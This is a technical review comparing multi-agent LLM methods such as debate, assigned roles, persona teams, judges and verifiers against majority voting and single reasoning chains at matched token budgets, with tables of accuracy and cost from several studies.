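### Why the studies disagree

The studies held different things equal:

| Study | Models | Held equal | Communication compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Cap on calls and total tokens | Behind or level |
| Choi and colleagues | Mainly 7–8B | Number of agents | Behind on average |
| *Think More or Read More?* | 3–12B | Window and number of agents | Behind in small windows, level in large ones |
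| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Mainly 7–8B | Number of agents and rounds | Behind or level |
| *Sample More, Reflect Less* | 1.5–7B | Generated tokens | No reliable advantage |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 8B and 70B | Estimated running time | Ahead |

The choice of cost measure explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. In three of the studies that found no advantage for debate, debate had more tokens than the method it was compared with, so a stricter measure would make it look worse. Wunderlich's measure favors methods that process a lot of input, but the small mixture-of-agents appears to keep its lead however tokens are counted. This is an estimate from typical lengths, because the paper doesn't report how many tokens each setting used.

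Context limits explain debate's largest defeats. *Think More or Read More?* tested this directly by enlarging the window, and debate's deficit shrank from tens of points to nothing. Wunderlich and colleagues gave each call its own context, so reading didn't reduce the room for reasoning. But context limits don't explain debate's wins on MMLU-Pro, because a larger window only closed the deficit and didn't put debate ahead. The test with very large windows also covered only one small model on one easy benchmark.

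Tuning the number of agents and rounds probably matters too. In Wunderlich's experiments, debate worked best with two rounds and, on MMLU-Pro with the 70B model, with four agents. Those results suggest that Bertalanič and Fortuna chose poorly in using ten agents and three rounds throughout. Yet the 980 settings included groups of four agents with a single revision, and debate seldom won in those either.

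The type of question may also affect which method does better. Voting had its biggest leads in arithmetic and grade-school mathematics, while most of debate's better results came on multiple-choice questions about knowledge or common sense. A peer's message might more easily remind an agent of a fact than help it correct a calculation. No study isolates the effect of question type, and even on MMLU-Pro, different models gave opposite results. When *Think More or Read More?* used the best group size for debate on that test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.0% by debating and 52.6% by voting.

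Perhaps stronger models make better use of what they read. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with tree-of-thoughts, in which a model proposes partial solutions and decides which to pursue. On a number puzzle, tree-of-thoughts did much better than voting when both used GPT-4, but much worse when both used GPT-3.5. The evidence on model size is mixed for debate. The 32B Qwen debaters still did worse than self-correction, while mixture-of-agents did well even with an 8B model. Nobody has run the same procedures on the same questions across this range of sizes.

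Given their margins of error, the studies may not disagree about debate. A lead of 1.3 points is compatible with no difference, which is what the tests with ample context found. The result for mixture-of-agents is more substantial, and none of the other studies tested that method. The closest is Choi and colleagues' version of debate, in which a central agent combined its peers' answers, and it did worst of all. Their central agents were small models, and the procedures differ in other ways, so this poor result doesn't refute Wunderlich's. A better test would compare mixture-of-agents with votes over many samples on the same questions, using paired intervals and settings chosen beforehand.

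### Tests on reasoning models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that do not reason at length before answering, which Wunderlich and colleagues list as a limitation. *Think More or Read More?* predicts that models with reasoning chains of thousands of tokens would need much larger windows before debate stopped crowding out their reasoning, but it did not test this prediction.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a small test with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, using 100 questions from each of their benchmarks:

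| Method | GSM-Hard (%) | MMLU-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Vote among ten opening answers | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Self-correction, then a vote | 73.6 | 87.0 |
| Debate, then a vote | 72.0 | 90.0 |

On MMLU-Hard, debate scored higher than every alternative. Agents changed their answers much less often than the non-reasoning models had, and mostly for the better. In the first round of revision, 3.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. But debate's four-point lead over the vote is a difference of only four questions. Even if debate had corrected four answers and spoiled none, the lead would not be significant in a paired test (p = 0.125).

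The paper reports that debate used 21,472 tokens per question, 14.6 times as many as a single agent. This figure is probably too low. A single agent used 1,473 tokens, so ten opening answers would take about 14,700, but the paper reports only about 13,200 for all of self-correction, which begins with ten such answers. The reported totals may therefore cover only the last round. If so, and if both rounds of revision used the same number of tokens, the full debate used about 58,000 tokens, or 39 times as many as the single agent. The paper doesn't include a vote that used that many tokens for comparison.

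Tran and Kiela also tested debate on larger reasoning models, and a single call matched or beat it at most of the budgets. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

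## Equal-budget tests of assigned roles

Systems with assigned roles often also add a judge, a new answer format or a second model. To justify the tokens it uses, such a system should be more accurate than both a vote over repeated samples and one long chain of thought on the same token budget. These baselines are the simplest ways to use extra calls and extra thinking, respectively. Most experiments give only one of them a comparable budget.

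### A panel of medical specialists

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* reports the most favorable result for assigned roles. Its system, CAMP, reads a hospital note with the discharge diagnoses removed and tries to pick the correct ones from a list of 6 to 12 candidates. A model call playing the attending physician first judges each candidate and recruits three specialists suited to the case. Each specialist then votes to keep or refuse each candidate, or stays neutral, and quotes evidence from the note.

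If the specialists who take a side all agree, their verdict stands when they outnumber the neutral ones; otherwise, the attending physician's first judgment stands. If they disagree, another model call is used to decide between their arguments, and the result can favor the minority. In one case, two specialists rejected mastitis because the patient had no abscess or general inflammation. A third specialist pointed to local redness and swelling, and the attending physician correctly accepted the diagnosis.

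These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on 2,000 notes. The F1 score penalizes both missed and wrong diagnoses, and the last column is the share of notes where the method chose exactly the right set of diagnoses.

| Method | Tokens per note | F1 | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1,908 | 78.7 | 44.3 |
| Self-consistency, ten paths | 19,079 | 78.9 | 45.1 |
| Majority voting | 6,252 | 85.8 | 66.6 |
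| Critic ("Devil's Advocate") | 18,673 | 83.1 | 57.2 |
| Fixed specialists (MedAgents) | 19,721 | 82.8 | 56.7 |
| CAMP | 15,458 | 87.5 | 67.1 |

Self-consistency used ten times as many tokens as one call and gained almost nothing, while CAMP gained nearly nine points with fewer tokens. But the paper states that every call ran at a temperature of 0, so the ten paths would be nearly identical. Liang and colleagues' debate experiment may have had the same problem. The comparison shows that repeating one answer ten times is wasteful, but it is no evidence about whether roles do better than a vote among varied samples.

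Majority voting did much better than self-consistency with a third of the tokens. Neither method has specialist roles, but their prompts differ. Under the single-call prompt, the model lists the diagnoses that the note supports. Under the majority-vote prompt, it decides separately whether to keep or remove each candidate, gives a brief reason, and must remove a candidate when the evidence is weak. The voters' prompts are the same apart from an agent number, so at a temperature of 0 the voters too should mostly agree. Most of the seven-point gain therefore probably came from the new answer format, not from voting. One call with the keep-or-remove prompt would test this, but the study didn't include one.

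Majority voting is the fairer baseline because CAMP's specialists also decide on every candidate separately. CAMP beat it by 1.7 points of F1 but used 2.5 times as many tokens. Out of 2,000 notes, CAMP got 11 more exactly right. In a paired test, that 11-note difference would be significant only if fewer than about 32 notes were exactly right under one method but not the other.

Results with other models are better for CAMP. With GPT-OSS-20B, CAMP scored 82.2, compared with 75.8 for a single call and 74.0 for majority voting. The answer format can't explain that gain. With Gemma-3-27B, CAMP scored 85.1, above majority voting (78.2) but slightly below the critic (85.6) and the fixed specialists (85.3). With the much stronger GPT-5.4, CAMP beat a single call by 1.4 points. The researchers didn't run the other methods with that model because of their cost. The paper gives token counts only for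 Llama.

On 200 notes, F1 rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, but was between 67.2 and 68.2 with four to seven. The paper attributes this to later specialists repeating views the panel already has, which is also the usual criticism of later samples in self-consistency.

### Reviewers, and roles inside one call

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models its roles on academic peer review. One model call, the author, writes a solution. Several reviewers each return a decision to accept or reject it, a confidence score and reasons. A meta-reviewer combines the reviews and either accepts the solution or sends the author suggestions for a revision. The reviewers don't solve the problem from scratch or read one another's comments, so the method uses about half as many tokens as debate.

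The team tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives averages over the five on GPQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects:

| Method | GPQA (%) | Tokens | MMLU (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain-of-thought | 39.4 | 710 | 73.8 | 390 |
| Self-consistency | 41.7 | 2,790 | 74.9 | 1,610 |
| Debate | 44.2 | 14,010 | 75.7 | 7,330 |
| MARS | 45.2 | 6,030 | 76.4 | 3,770 |

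MARS beat self-consistency with every model on both tests, by 0.7 to 7.7 points, but it used more than twice as many tokens. Self-consistency used about as many tokens as four chains, and MARS used enough for about nine. The paper makes a good case for reviewers over debate, but it leaves open whether they are better than a vote among more chains. On GSM8K, however, self-consistency with GPT-3.5 scored 77.0% and MARS 75.7%.

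*Adversarial Review* (2026) tested MARS with one author agent, three reviewers and a meta-reviewer on 105 coding tasks. MARS solved 85%, about five points more than a single call, self-refinement or simpler arrangements with one or two reviewers. The paper describes this gain as small for the computation that five agents require.

In *One Model, Many Minds*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Mixture of Roles, a method that puts several roles into a single call by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They start with seven role descriptions, such as mathematician, skeptic and doctor, and measure how each one changes the activations. The average change for each role gives a "steering vector", which pushes the model toward that role when added to its activations. Training then refines the vectors and a small router that chooses and blends several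 of them for each question, while leaving the model itself unchanged.

On five tests of knowledge, mathematics and medicine, Mixture of Roles raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3%. The best multi-agent system, AgentVerse, also scored 69.3%. With Qwen3-8B, Mixture of Roles scored 71.5% and AgentVerse scored 72.4%. On average, Mixture of Roles used about a twentieth as many tokens as the multi-agent systems.

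This is a large saving, but the gain may not come from role training. The researchers optimized the vectors and router, partly by rewarding successful answers, while the multi-agent systems received no such training. A trained prompt with no roles reached 68.0% on Llama and 70.0% on Qwen. Ordinary, untrained role descriptions improved the average by only 0.7 points on Llama and 0.1 on Qwen. The experiment has no self-consistency baseline, although the multi-agent systems' token budget would have allowed a vote over about 20 samples. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell model access don't usually provide.

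### Four roles against one long chain

Tran and Kiela tested roles over a wide range of budgets on FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue, whose questions require linking four facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The four roles (two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic) together had the same thinking budget as the single call.

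Debate in this study means that two agents answer, each criticizes and improves the other's answer, and a judge picks one of the results. In the ensemble, several workers answer independently at a higher temperature and a judge chooses one answer. The other two systems begin with a planner, which divides the question into either successive steps or separate subtasks. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over the four models and two tests at each thinking-token budget:

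| System | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| One chain, prompted to think longer | 33.7 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| Four roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble with a judge | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
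| Successive steps | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Separate subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, one chain scored 41.8%. The four roles needed a budget of 5,000 to score almost as high. Between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the roles improved by 4.2 points and the single chain by only 0.8. At 10,000, the roles matched the single chain on average but didn't beat it. This suggests that the roles did worse at small budgets mainly because each had too few tokens to reason with.

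The results behind this average differ by model. At the largest budget, the roles scored 0.9 to 2.6 points higher than one chain on both tests with both Gemini models. With the DeepSeek-trained model on MuSiQue, they scored 6.3 points lower. The Gemini results are the best evidence for roles in this study, but the reported thinking-token counts were three to four times as high for the roles as for the single chain, which stopped far short of its limit.

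A single call can also do part of a skeptic's job when the "think longer" prompt makes it compare interpretations before answering. On MuSiQue with the two Gemini models, a single call with this prompt beat the four roles in eight of ten comparisons at budgets of 500 tokens or more. On FRAMES, however, the prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0% at a budget of 500 tokens.

The roles also beat the ensemble at every budget, by 4.8 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 at 10,000. Unlike self-consistency, the ensemble uses a judge instead of a majority vote to pick the final answer. If five workers answer 1912, 1912, 1912, 1921 and 1934, a vote returns 1912, while a judge can choose any of the answers. The judge sees only the workers' final answers, so it can't compare their reasoning and has to rely on its own knowledge. It may reject a correct majority answer or choose a correct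 minority one, so we can't tell from the ensemble's score how a vote would have done or whether the roles would have beaten it.

The roles had another advantage over the ensemble, because the call that combined their work received their analyses as well as their answers. A better control would have given four solvers the same instructions and sent their analyses to the same final call. Any difference between that system and the four roles would come from the role descriptions.

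Some roles also had little material to use on these questions. The prompts printed in the paper contain the question but no documents, so the fact extractor could list only facts from the question or the model's training. The test therefore couldn't show whether extraction helps with a long report full of irrelevant material.

The closest test of that idea used the step-by-step pipeline instead of the roles. Tran and Kiela gave Qwen3-30B a budget of 1,000 tokens and, according to the paper's appendix, damaged the model's own reasoning just before it wrote an answer, rather than a source document. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the pipeline scored 22.5% and the single chain 20.0%. When they added 30 irrelevant sentences instead, the single chain stayed ahead, 25.6% to 23.3%. The experiment therefore tests recovery from damaged reasoning, which is a different problem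 from finding facts in a long input.

Of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 72 only with the pipeline and 124 only with the single chain. By dividing each question, the pipeline covered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This helped when the single chain had explored too little, but at other times the pipeline's reasoning strayed from the question. In 23 of the pipeline's 124 losses, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

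### A Tribunal against five votes

Pavlíček and colleagues provide the closest comparison of assigned roles with a vote when both use a similar number of tokens. They selected 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with verdicts from professional fact-checkers. For each claim, every method received the same evidence and could not search for more. The evidence consisted of the annotators' questions and answers about the claim, mixed with similar items about other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

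The baseline was one call to Qwen 3.5 9B, which read the evidence and gave a verdict. The vote repeated this call five times with the evidence in different orders, which supplied some variety even though the temperature was 0. The role-based method, called a Tribunal, works as follows:

1. An advocate and a challenger separately propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the evidence.
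2. A program checks that the quotations are really there.
3. An auditor reads each quotation, without knowing which side proposed it or what it is supposed to prove, and decides whether it supports or contradicts the claim.
4. The program keeps a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no further rule blocks it.
5. If the remaining findings are enough for a verdict, the Tribunal issues a "certificate". Otherwise it abstains.

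The researchers also combined the two approaches by letting a certificate replace the single judge's verdict. If the Tribunal abstained, the judge's verdict stood. All roles in the table use the same 9B model, and differences are in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Method | Correct of 300 | Difference from one judge | Tokens per claim | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | | 3,754 | 46 |
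| Vote of five | 196 | +3.3 (0.3 to 6.7) | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | −7.3 (−12.7 to −2.0) | 17,244 | 111 |
| Judge corrected by Tribunal | 195 | +3.0 (0.0 to 6.0) | about 21,000 | 157 |

The roles worked poorly as a replacement for the judge but reasonably well as a second opinion. The corrected judge did about as well as the vote. It used around 12% more tokens but took less time to run, because the Tribunal's calls are shorter. The interval for the difference runs from 4.0 points in the vote's favor to 3.3 points in the Tribunal's, so either could still have a modest advantage.

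On its own, the Tribunal did badly because it often abstained. It abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. The scoring counted an abstention as "not enough information", so some abstentions were correct. When the Tribunal issued a certificate, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge's decided verdicts. The Tribunal also almost never returned a verdict of conflicting evidence, so it got most of the 45 claims with that correct verdict wrong. This added little to its gap with the judge, which got only seven of them right.

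The program's rules caused some abstentions. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The single judge correctly refuted it. In a Tribunal using a larger model, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But the program rejected the finding because its rule for comparing numbers required the claim to state a time period, and it didn't. Every version of the Tribunal abstained on this claim.

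On the 166 claims with certificates, the Tribunal was right on 130 and the judge on 121. Where certificates replaced the judge's verdict, they corrected 16 errors and introduced 7, a net gain of nine claims. The simpler method of reordering the evidence and voting gained ten.

The researchers varied which model filled each role and found that the auditor mattered most. Switching the proposers between 9B and 27B models changed whether the Tribunal was right for 8% to 10% of claims. Switching between a single judge and the vote made about as much difference, at 8%. Changing the auditor's size affected 19% to 20%. With the same proposers, the 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and the 27B auditor accepted 68.

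For example, one claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the sentence but didn't name the men. As a judge, the 9B model accepted the claim, while the 27B model required evidence for the names. Each Tribunal followed its auditor, so the one with the 9B auditor certified the claim and the one with the 27B auditor abstained. The auditor thus acts much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time, and the advocate and challenger add little beyond choosing the quotations.

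A larger auditor didn't make the certificates more reliable, and neither did one from another company. Certificates were right 77% to 81% of the time in all six arrangements. Google's Gemma 4 31B made mistakes very similar to those of the 27B Qwen model, so it added little independence as the auditor. The biggest improvement came from combining 27B proposers with the 9B auditor, which raised the 27B judge from 156 correct verdicts to 186, but a single call to the 9B judge also got 186 right.

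The quotations make the Tribunal's decisions easier to inspect, though a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. In a second test, the researchers removed all evidence about each claim and left only items about other claims. The Tribunal still issued certificates for 38 claims, and the judge reached a decision on 43. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both proposers quoted an item about a prank website called React 365, and the auditor accepted it as evidence against the claim.

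Pavlíček and colleagues switched off the models' separate reasoning output in all of these tests, so the study doesn't show how one judge would have done with 20,000 tokens of reasoning. An earlier experiment, in which the Tribunal could search archived web pages, was less favorable to roles. On 100 new claims, the Tribunal used about 103,000 tokens per claim and got 36 right, while one judge used 4,268 and got 39 right.

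### Personas and teams of different models

A role can be a job, such as checking quotations, or just a character for the model to adopt. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested characters with 23 small models. The researchers wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and for each model chose the three that differed most in its internal representations. The agents debated for three rounds, with or without these personas. The debates were again compared with a vote over nine samples, matched by generated tokens.

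| Test | Single agent (%) | Vote of nine (%) | Debate (%) | Debate with personas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.9 |

Personas removed more than half of debate's gain over a single agent. To test whether the personas were too different to understand one another, the researchers built 11 teams for each model, ranging from three very similar personas to three very different ones. The most similar team did worst. Compared with debate without personas, it scored 4.3 points lower on GSM8K, 4.2 lower on MMLU and 7.3 lower on the commonsense questions. Making the personas more different recovered part of the loss.

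The paper therefore attributes the loss to adopting a persona, not to the variety among personas, and suggests that adopting one uses up capacity a small model needs to answer the question. The length of the persona explained little of the loss. More capable models lost less, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. The largest, Llama 4 Scout, scored higher with personas than with a vote, 87% to 83% on MMLU and 91% to 89% on the commonsense questions. These differences are small for tests of 100 questions, but they are a reason not to assume that personas hurt strong models in the same way.

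Within each model, how much a team's opening answers disagreed was practically unrelated to how different its personas were. This bears on the redundancy claim because more varied personas should produce more disagreement if personas make agents think differently. The difference between two role descriptions is therefore a poor guide to whether agents given those roles will make different mistakes.

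These personas were ways of thinking or speaking rather than jobs such as extracting facts or checking a proof, and the researchers chose them for variety, not for how well they suited the questions. The result is strong evidence against using such personas in small models, but weaker evidence against roles with a specific task.

The study also built 80 teams of three different models. They averaged 88.4% after three rounds of debate, while voting over nine separate answers from the same models gave 89.4%, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.6 points for the difference. Some teams did benefit from combining different models, but they didn't need debate to do so. In 19 combinations of team and test, a debating team of weak or medium models beat its best member by at least ten points. The average gain over the best member in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting.

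Debate did help Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed group on GSM-Hard, but that result comes from one pair of models. The 80 teams are better evidence of what usually happens, though some pairs may be exceptions.

### What a role contributes

A role can supply a new instruction, new information, a different model or a check on another call's work. The table shows which of these four differ in each comparison, leaving aside the number of calls and tokens. Only a comparison with a single "yes" can isolate the effect of one of the four.

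| Comparison | Instruction | Information | Model | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMP and majority voting | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MARS and self-consistency | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Four roles and one chain | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tribunal and vote of five | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tribunals with different auditors | No | No | Yes | No |
| Debate with and without personas | Yes | No | No | No |

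Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, separate two kinds of instruction that often go together in a role prompt. They gave GPT-4o-mini five data-science tasks, either with no role or with a label such as "data scientist" or "engineer". They then added an expert's procedure for the task to each of these prompts. These are F1 scores on the four classification tasks:

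| Task | No role | "Data scientist" label | Procedure, no role | Procedure and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |

The label made almost no difference by itself, while the procedure brought large gains on three of the four tasks, even without a label. On the fifth task, predicting a number, neither had much effect. Good instructions can be worth their tokens, but they can go in an ordinary prompt to a single agent. The procedure also came from an expert, so it may have contained knowledge that the model lacked, whereas a critic told only to look for mistakes gets no such knowledge.

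Orogat and colleagues also tested whether new information helps, by giving the model a tool that describes the dataset. On WiFi, this raised F1 from 37.3 to 62.0 without a role and to as much as 78.6 with one. It made little difference on Yelp and Volkert, and on EU-IT it lowered the score from 35.0 to 25.6. The researchers argue that the description helped when the model's difficulty was unfamiliarity with the data, but not when it was choosing a method. This experiment didn't match token use. In the studies that compared roles with votes or a single chain, every call worked from the same question or evidence, so they can't show what happens when one role has a document or search result that the others lack.

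Only the Tribunal experiments changed the model in one role while keeping the procedure the same. Their results suggest choosing the auditor's model by how it judges similar evidence rather than by its size or manufacturer. The improvement was largest when the Tribunal's mistakes overlapped least with those of the judge it corrected. The 27B judge benefited most, but it also had more wrong verdicts to correct, so the low overlap may not be the only reason.

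The effect of checking is harder to isolate because the Tribunal adds proposers, a quotation check, an auditor and a set of rules all at once, and MARS adds both reviewers and a chance to revise. A direct test would give the same author either a reviewer's comments or a second, independent solution, using the same number of calls and tokens in each case. If the author did no better with the comments than with the other solution, the reviewer's role would have added nothing beyond another attempt.

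## What a judge adds for its tokens

Once a model has answered a question several times, the remaining tokens can go to another answer or to a judge that chooses among the existing ones. Another answer may be the first correct one, or it may add a vote for the correct answer. A judge that only selects can't produce a correct answer, but it can pick a correct one that would lose a vote.

The price of judging depends mainly on how much the judge writes. With the 200-token question and 300-token replies used earlier, a judge that reads five solutions has 1,700 input tokens. If it writes only the letter of its choice, it uses as many total tokens as 3.4 samples but, at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, costs the same as one. If it reasons for 300 tokens first, it uses as many total tokens as four samples and costs about as much as two.

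### How a judge can lose to a vote

Choosing better among the same candidates can raise accuracy no higher than oracle accuracy, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each. The vote is right on 75 questions, the correct answer appears but loses on 10, and no sample is correct on 15. Oracle accuracy is 85%, so the gap is 10 points. A judge then recovers 4 of the 10 outvoted answers but overturns 6 of the 75 correct ones. It scores 73%, two points below the vote, although it kept the right answer 92% of the time when the vote had found it. In general:

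change in accuracy = recovery rate × share outvoted − harm rate × share the vote got right

In Park and colleagues' data, the vote was right on 75.0% of AIME problems and outvoted the correct answer on 8.1%. A judge that recovered half of those outvoted answers would leave accuracy unchanged if it also overturned 5.4% of the vote's correct ones. On the easier problems, where the vote was right on 96.5% and outvoted the correct answer on 2.6%, overturning just 1.3% would cancel the gain. To justify its tokens, a judge also has to be more accurate than a vote that spends them on more samples.

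### Proposing and evaluating in tree-of-thoughts

In their 2024 comparison of reasoning strategies, Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the budget for proposing solutions from the budget for evaluating them. They varied which model proposed partial solutions in tree-of-thoughts and which evaluated them, using 100 puzzles in which the player combines four numbers arithmetically to make 24.

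With GPT-4 as both proposer and evaluator, the method solved 76% of the puzzles for $159.87. With GPT-3.5 as evaluator, it solved 72% for $33.53. Using GPT-4 as the evaluator therefore cost $126 more and solved four more puzzles, a difference that could be chance. With GPT-3.5 as proposer and GPT-4 as evaluator, accuracy fell to 38%. Evaluation still mattered, because choosing branches at random lowered accuracy steeply.

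GPT-4 was also a poor judge of its own final answers. It approved 99.2% of its correct answers on GSM8K but rejected only 15.6% of its wrong ones. On the harder MATH problems, it rejected 46.1% of the wrong ones. Weighting votes by the model's confidence in each answer beat an unweighted vote on these two datasets and did worse on the other three.

### What written verification costs

A generative verifier writes out a check of a solution before it gives a verdict. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this approach with self-consistency at equal compute. Their verifier checks each solution several times, averages the verdicts and returns the solution with the highest score. Measured in solutions, the cost is

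S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. For their trained verifiers, λ was 2. With 32 checks, producing and checking a solution therefore costs 65 times as much as producing it.

With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, verification seemed efficient at first, because it matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. After the team counted the checks, it needed eight times as much compute as the vote. The pattern was similar for other models and tests:

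| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | Not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The gains are uncertain because the tests were small. The MATH test had only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most five problems. The compute figures are also approximate, because the team based λ on the limits on output length and didn't count the tokens the verifier reads. Counting those tokens would make verification look worse.

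Verification could eventually overtake voting because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, while a verifier can still find correct answers that were outvoted. A trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy. Even with a large budget, however, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. According to Singhi and colleagues' fitted curves, a tenfold increase in compute is best spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

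### Verifiers that only give a score

A discriminative verifier reads a solution and returns a score without generating text. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Scoring 32 solutions took 2% of the compute needed to generate them, which is less than generating one more solution would take. Checking each solution once with a generative verifier took over 50% more compute than generating the solutions.

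The team tested three ways of using the scores. One returns the solution with the highest score. Another, weighted voting, adds up the scores for each answer. Suppose three solutions to the treasure-chest problem end in 595 and score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, while one ends in 560 and scores 0.9. The highest score selects 560, but the weighted vote selects 595 by 1.8 to 0.9. The third, pessimistic verification, averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for less common answers. Its accuracy was within 0.6 points of weighted voting's on every test. The table compares the highest score and weighted voting with a plain vote, using 32 solutions:

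| Test | Plain vote (%) | Highest score (%) | Weighted vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| LiveBench Math | 67.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
| GPQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

Used alone, the verifier was less accurate than the vote on three of the four tests, but combining the two was more accurate than the vote alone on all four. With many candidates, a wrong solution is more likely to get a very high score, and the vote protects against that. The paper's intervals of about half a point cover only the random choice of samples, not the choice of questions. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem.

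Scoring an answer takes little compute once the verifier is trained, but this verifier's training data required ten models' answers to 32,000 math problems. That effort makes sense for a service that gets many similar questions. Although trained on math, the verifier also helped on GPQA's science questions.

### Choosing between another answer and a judgment

Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, let the procedure decide during each question whether to generate or judge. The same model does both jobs under a hard limit on total tokens. After each answer, BOSS follows these rules:

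1. If one answer has at least 70% of the samples and leads the runner-up by at least two, return it.
2. If the last four samples added no more than one new answer, at least two answers are competing and a comparison is affordable, stop generating and start judging.
3. Otherwise, generate another answer. If the budget is too small for that, return the most common one.

The judge reads the question and two solutions, each cut to 256 tokens, and writes only "A" or "B". It repeats each comparison up to three times with the solutions in random order, because judges can favor a solution for its position. BOSS keeps a win rate for each answer and uses the remaining tokens on the strongest contenders.

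The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro with limits of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. BOSS was the most accurate method in 22 of the 24 combinations. The table shows averages over the four tests for the 8B model with a limit of 4,000:

| Method | How it uses the budget | Tokens used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Samples until the budget runs out | 3,721 | 57.7 |
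| Adaptive-Consistency | Stops sampling when answers agree | 2,508 | 58.6 |
| TALE-EP | Adjusts the length of reasoning | 3,074 | 59.1 |
| League | Fixed split between answers and comparisons | 3,853 | 58.9 |
| BOSS | Decides when to start comparing | 3,947 | 60.5 |

BOSS beat self-consistency by 2.8 points with 6% more tokens. It would probably still be cheaper to run, because just over half of its tokens went to judging, and nearly all of those were cheaper input tokens. Its advantage disappeared at lower token use. At about 2,500 tokens per question, BOSS scored 58.4% and Adaptive-Consistency 58.6%.

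To isolate the judge's effect, Chang and colleagues applied different selection rules to the same candidate answers. A vote scored 58.4%, one comparison in a fixed order 59.1%, repeated comparisons in random order 60.3% and the full BOSS selector 60.5%. The full selector recovered 25.1% of the correct answers that had been outvoted and overturned 2.2% of the vote's correct ones. These figures imply that the correct answer was outvoted on roughly 13–14% of questions. The judge recovered about 3.4 points and lost about 1.3, leaving most of the gap between the vote and a perfect selector.

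The reported token counts don't fit the published rules. Judging can begin only after four samples, which would use about 3,400 tokens if each matched the 846-token average of a single greedy call. Yet the paper reports that 84% of runs reached judging and that generation averaged only 1,903 tokens. The tested procedure may have differed from the one described.

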